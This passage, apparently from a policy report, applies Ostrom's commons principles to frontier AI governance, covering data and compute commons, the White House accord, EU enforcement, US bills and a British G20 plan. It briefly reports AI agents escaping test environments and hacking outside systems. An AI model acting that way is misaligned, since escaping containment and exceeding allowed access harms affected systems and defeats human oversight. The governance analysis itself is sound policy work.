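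- they can monitor the resource and its use cheaply;
- the resource, its users, the technology and the economy change at a moderate pace;
- users often meet face to face and know each other well;
- they can keep outsiders away at low cost;
- they support monitoring and enforcement.

Few places meet all five conditions, but Dietz and colleagues did not conclude that a central authority should take over wherever users struggle. In Canada, the central officials who managed the northern cod fishery let it collapse after setting generous catch limits based on estimates that treated several distinct populations as one. Inshore fishers had been catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the estimates, but the officials ignored them.

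Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked which of Ostrom's principles would still apply to worldwide resources and to the risks of emerging technologies. He rejected only the one about boundaries, because nobody can draw a boundary around the climate, and kept the rest, some with important changes. In a village, the users make good monitors because they suffer if the resource fails. Large polluters often pass the damage to other people and have reason to under-report it, so Stern wanted monitors who were independent of them and answered to everyone affected. He also warned that letting users write their own rules can backfire when they can shift the harm to others. AI developers are in a similar position if most of the harm from their systems would fall on the public.

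Stern added four principles: invest in science, bring scientists together with the people affected, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. He hoped commons research would add non-governmental bodies to the options of treaties, national regulation and market prices. One possibility was to publicise which companies behave well or badly, because even a multinational may protect its reputation with customers.

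Ostrom argued for a polycentric approach to climate change in a 2009 paper for the World Bank. She thought it was a mistake to wait for one global treaty, because households, cities and states could start cutting emissions immediately and learn from each other. Many cuts also bring local benefits, such as lower fuel bills or cleaner air, so people have some reason to make them whatever the rest of the world does. She accepted that polluters might move to places with weaker rules, that others would free-ride, and that smaller efforts could not solve the whole problem without global action. Carbon dioxide has continued to build up since then. Her argument fits some AI safety work, since a company gains customers by making its products more reliable. It fits restraint much less well, because a company that delays a profitable model gets no comparable benefit.

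The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had more success. Dietz and colleagues report that the concentration of these chemicals was rising faster than that of carbon dioxide before the treaty, but had levelled off by the early 2000s. The treaty barred its members from trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so countries that refused to join lost markets and suppliers. Poorer countries received extra time and money. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

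The treaty is a good precedent for putting pressure on countries that stay out, and access to advanced chips might provide similar leverage for AI. But the treaty had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, they noticed an unexpected rise in one banned chemical and later traced much of it to eastern China.

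### How frontier AI compares

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, meet one of the favourable conditions fairly clearly because there are few of them, as there were in the eight-player laboratory experiments. Competition law may limit what they can agree, and the group will grow if others learn to build similar systems cheaply. It is also uncertain how much small numbers help, since *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* lists the effects of group size and of differences among users as two remaining puzzles. American and Chinese companies differ more than Swiss cattle owners did, and they answer to rival governments.

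People disagree about whether anyone can see the resource well enough. Large data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power, but they find it much harder to learn what the developer is training or what the finished model can do. Players in the laboratory experiments saw their group's total after every round, but nobody can give developers a comparable figure for society's capacity to absorb AI.

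AI developers deal with each other repeatedly. They release models one after another, hire each other's staff and expect to meet again in the market, which gives their promises some force. People dispute whether this will last, because the promises would lose their force if one developer could gain lasting dominance. Either way, AI changes so fast that, unlike Törbel's 1517 rule about winter hay, which still made sense generations later, a rule about AI may need rewriting within a year or two.

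The large potential gains from cheating count against self-governance in AI. Giving laboratory players 25 tokens instead of 10 more than doubled the rate of cheating, even though the sums were still small. A villager who broke the rules by taking an extra cow up the mountain gained only that cow's summer grazing, whereas a developer that breaks an agreement might gain a market worth many billions, and its government might welcome the military advantage. Fines that only remind people of their promises, like those used in the villages Ostrom studied, would probably be too weak for AI.

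Only some of the damage from AI can be reversed. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot and repair some of the harm, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once thieves have copied it, and nobody could undo a catastrophe that killed millions. Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Stern made a similar point about the climate: carbon dioxide affects it for at least a thousand years, so people get no second chance. Villagers could overgraze a pasture, see the result and tighten their rules. AI developers can learn from small accidents in the same way, provided those happen before an irreversible one.

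## The record of AI governance measured against the eight principles

### Shared data, computers and models

People already run some parts of AI as commons in Ostrom's sense. Eduardo Garrido-Merchán catalogues them in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. He divides AI into five layers of resources: data, computing power, models, energy, and shared knowledge, which includes the tests and software libraries that the whole field uses. For each layer he asks how well existing institutions carry out each of Ostrom's eight principles, forty questions in all.

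Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but the labour and equipment behind it can run short, as Garrido-Merchán argues, following work by Charlotte Hess and Ostrom. Somebody has to clean the data, keep track of consent, host the files and defend the licence. A public test of AI ability also loses its value once developers train models on its questions. Most of these are problems of upkeep, like keeping an irrigation ditch clear, rather than of overuse, like overgrazing a pasture.

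Garrido-Merchán finds ten recurring types of institution:

| Type | What members share | How it works, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Data | A trustee must manage people's data in their interest |
| Data cooperative | Data | Members own it, as in a credit union |
| Open dataset | Data, knowledge | Common Voice, a collection of donated speech |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | Data | A people decides together how others may use data about it |
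| Federated learning consortium | Data, computing | Hospitals train one model without pooling patient records |
| Public computing | Computing, energy | EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputers |
| Open model collaboration | Computing, models, knowledge | BLOOM, a language model |
| Open-source knowledge | Knowledge | Volunteers maintain software libraries |
| Energy cooperative | Energy, computing | Members share surplus power |
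| Public AI | All five layers | Publicly funded data, computers and models |

He rates the data layer as the most evenly developed, and graduated sanctions and the whole energy layer as the weakest. A hospital consortium, for example, can expel a member that sends in corrupted results, but it has no milder penalty. He made the ratings himself, on a four-point scale, and calls them "a map, not a measurement". They cover only whether institutions have rules of a given kind, not whether the rules work. Cox and colleagues had evidence on that question because they could compare successful communities with failed ones.

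Garrido-Merchán argues that institutions last longer if they share several layers of AI, such as models, data and computing power. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run it. But outsiders still can't build the next model if the company keeps its training data secret and owns the only computers powerful enough to train it. The argument is plausible, but most of his examples are too recent to test it.

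BigScience, an open scientific collaboration, trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. Garrido-Merchán rates such projects as strong on boundaries, monitoring and members' say in the rules. Researchers measured BLOOM's carbon emissions at about 25 tonnes for the electricity used in the final training run, or about 50 tonnes including overheads and equipment manufacture. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model of nearly the same size, researchers estimated 552 tonnes. Garrido-Merchán attributes the contrast partly to governance. Shared governance may well explain why BLOOM's figures are so detailed, but much of the difference in emissions comes from France's largely nuclear electricity.

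BLOOM's licence forbids certain harmful uses, but its makers have no practical way to see what people do with a downloaded copy, and no minor penalties to impose if they discover a violation. BigScience, the project that built BLOOM, was planned as a one-year workshop, so BLOOM is better evidence that strangers can build a model together than that they can govern one for long.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in rural New Zealand, drew its boundary more tightly. *AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) describes how it collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent, and trained a model of the Māori language on its own hardware. It also wrote a licence meant to keep others from using the recordings against the community. The people who supplied the data are largely the people misuse would hurt, so they have much the same reason to guard it as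 Törbel's villagers had to guard their pasture.

*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) turns the eight principles into practical questions for groups that want to do something similar. For the seventh principle, Ostrom emphasized that governments should respect the rules users had made, while the framework emphasizes that users should consider how far their decisions fit data protection law.

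Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, reports that a university curriculum on the responsible use of language models puts all eight principles into practice. This is the most complete match that anyone has reported, and one of the smallest. Researchers agree on how much help from AI is acceptable at each stage of a project, check each other's citations and sources, and respond to lapses with steps ranging from a mild correction to compulsory disclosure. Harré made this assessment himself, based on pilot work that he also wrote up, and he gives no figures on whether anyone's conduct improved.

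Harré also models graduated sanctions with a simple prisoner's dilemma. Cheating saves a player one year in jail whatever the other player does, but the penalty for cheating grows with each earlier offence. If it grows by 0.4 years each time, the first offence carries no penalty, the second carries 0.4 years, the third 0.8 and the fourth 1.2. Only the fourth penalty exceeds the year saved, so a player who thinks only about the current round cheats three times before stopping. Harré points out that a player who looks ahead may stop sooner. A university can tolerate that many offences when they are careless citations, but three releases of a dangerous model could do enormous damage.

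### What the leading companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

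The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House announced one. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce controls by 31 December. These include controls to stop its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

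The table compares the accord with three other arrangements, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats. The entries and the verdicts that follow are editorial judgments based on the public record, not published scores.

| Arrangement | Who is inside | Who monitors | What a breach costs | Who makes the rules |
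|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | Company teams, hired auditors, board committees | No set penalty | The companies, with White House help |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that join | Mostly the members | No published penalty | The members |
| Anthropic's commitments on pausing | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Public criticism | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's standards for release | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | A delayed product, if OpenAI so decides | OpenAI |

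Read literally, the accord does well on Ostrom's principles about rule-making and monitoring. The companies practically wrote the rules, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the text and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will also choose their own auditors, and the review by Cox and colleagues found that monitors who answer to users were the feature most closely tied to success.

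But Stern's case for independent monitors implies that if most of the harm from AI falls on the public, a monitor should answer to the public and not only to the companies. The public had some representation, because administration officials helped shape the accord. However, Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so his officials had their own reasons to keep the rules light.

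Internal monitoring also fails if nobody acts on it. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A hired auditor could help by recording such warnings, but under the accord's published terms the same executives still decide whether to act on them.

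The accord is weakest on penalties. It sets none, although players in the laboratory experiments cheated more when they had more to gain.

A company can easily take back a promise it makes alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in a campaign that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). More than a thousand people had signed the campaign's statement by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety, which organised it. The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The criticism evidently did not keep investors away, though the company could still lose customers or staff over it.

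Such a commitment is fragile because it requires nothing of anyone else, unlike the promises that Ostrom's villagers made to each other. A joint promise to pause, binding on each company only if the others kept it, would be more likely to hold. None of the accord's dated commitments limits what a company may build or how quickly.

OpenAI has held a model back without an outside order. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is stronger evidence of restraint than a signature on a pledge, because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. But the sacrifice was fairly small, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI also wrote the standard and judged the result itself, so its rivals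 can't be sure that it would do the same when more was at stake.

The record on the other principles is mixed. Each company sets its own minimum standards under the accord, so it can fit them to its circumstances or set them low. The published commitments include no quick way to settle disputes, such as Valencia's water court. The companies have the government's blessing, which roughly satisfies the seventh principle, but they remain unsure how closely competitors may cooperate. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for "legal certainty" that developers may work together on safety. The accord's "four layers of controls and auditing" differ from the layers of organisation in Ostrom's eighth principle. Hers were groups of users nested inside larger groups, while the accord's all consist of people whom a single company employs, hires or appoints.

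### Developers outside the boundary

The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the accord, but Stan reports that neither company signed. No Chinese developer signed either. A village could remove a stranger's cows from the mountain, but the six signatories have no power to stop anyone else from training a model.

The outsiders are not far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by about six. If the leaders stopped improving their models and Kimi's developer kept up its pace, Kimi would catch up in about three months and be ahead after six.

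The real margin may be larger, because leading companies have stronger models they haven't released, and because followers learn partly from leaders, so a pause by the leaders might slow everyone down. The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider one in cybersecurity. Even so, a club of American companies could achieve months of delay at most, unless it brought the others in.

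Downloadable weights also make a model's boundary very hard to defend. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, a community can study and share the model, but anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and no monitor can count the copies.

### What governments can compel

European law reaches more developers because it applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the European Union, wherever they are based. Amazon, Microsoft and Chinese developers therefore can't avoid it by declining to sign. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*,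 August 2026).

The Commission is independent of the developers and can start with questions before moving up to fines or a ban, so its powers are closer to graduated sanctions than anything in the accord. The fines may be too small, however. A company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it expects the Commission to catch half of all breaches, the expected fine is at most €750 million, and a breach that earns more than that is still profitable. Losing the European market would hurt more, but that threat is weak against a developer that publishes its weights online and earns little in Europe.

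The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The regulator's first big cases would therefore be based on the companies' own disclosures. Some lawyers also argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the law (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026).

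Affected people have more say in European law than in the accord, since they elect the European Parliament and the governments that passed it. People elsewhere have much less say. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of officials and experts, some of whom warned that Europe's technical standards could become the world's standards through a process that outsiders find hard to influence. Some also thought that reconciling overlapping rules is hardest for small organisations and public bodies. Government rules can therefore fail Ostrom's third principle too, though usually less badly than rules that companies write for themselves.

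In the United States, most coercive regulation of AI is still only proposed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, and it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the Raymond Basin's watermaster measured everyone's pumping. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay three months behind the best public models, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best long before then.

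OpenAI also accepts that voluntary promises are not enough. Its June 2026 blueprint proposed yearly outside audits, enforceable penalties and a compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release. However, the evaluators could not block a model's release, and if they missed their deadline, the company could release it without penalty. The company would therefore make the final decision on release, whereas the three proposals in Congress would leave that decision to the government.

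The three proposals also differ from OpenAI's plan over the role of the states. They would leave stronger state laws in place. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national law on the work of California, New York and Illinois, which have served as testing grounds for rules on advanced AI, and then override state laws on the same risks. One set of rules would spare companies some duplicated effort. But the states could then no longer make up for a weak or slow national regulator, and that backup is one of the main reasons for having many authorities. At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants saw a similar danger in harmonising rules between countries, which can bring them all down to the level of the weakest.

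Britain hopes to draw the widest boundary. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use among the compact's subjects. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and no other arrangement here covers companies from both by agreement. The compact is still only a plan, and Britain has announced no inspectors or penalties for it. Countries would probably have to enforce it through their own laws. Burnham has indicated that Britain's AI bill should wait until governments have agreed on international principles, according to *Britain prioritises international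 agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).
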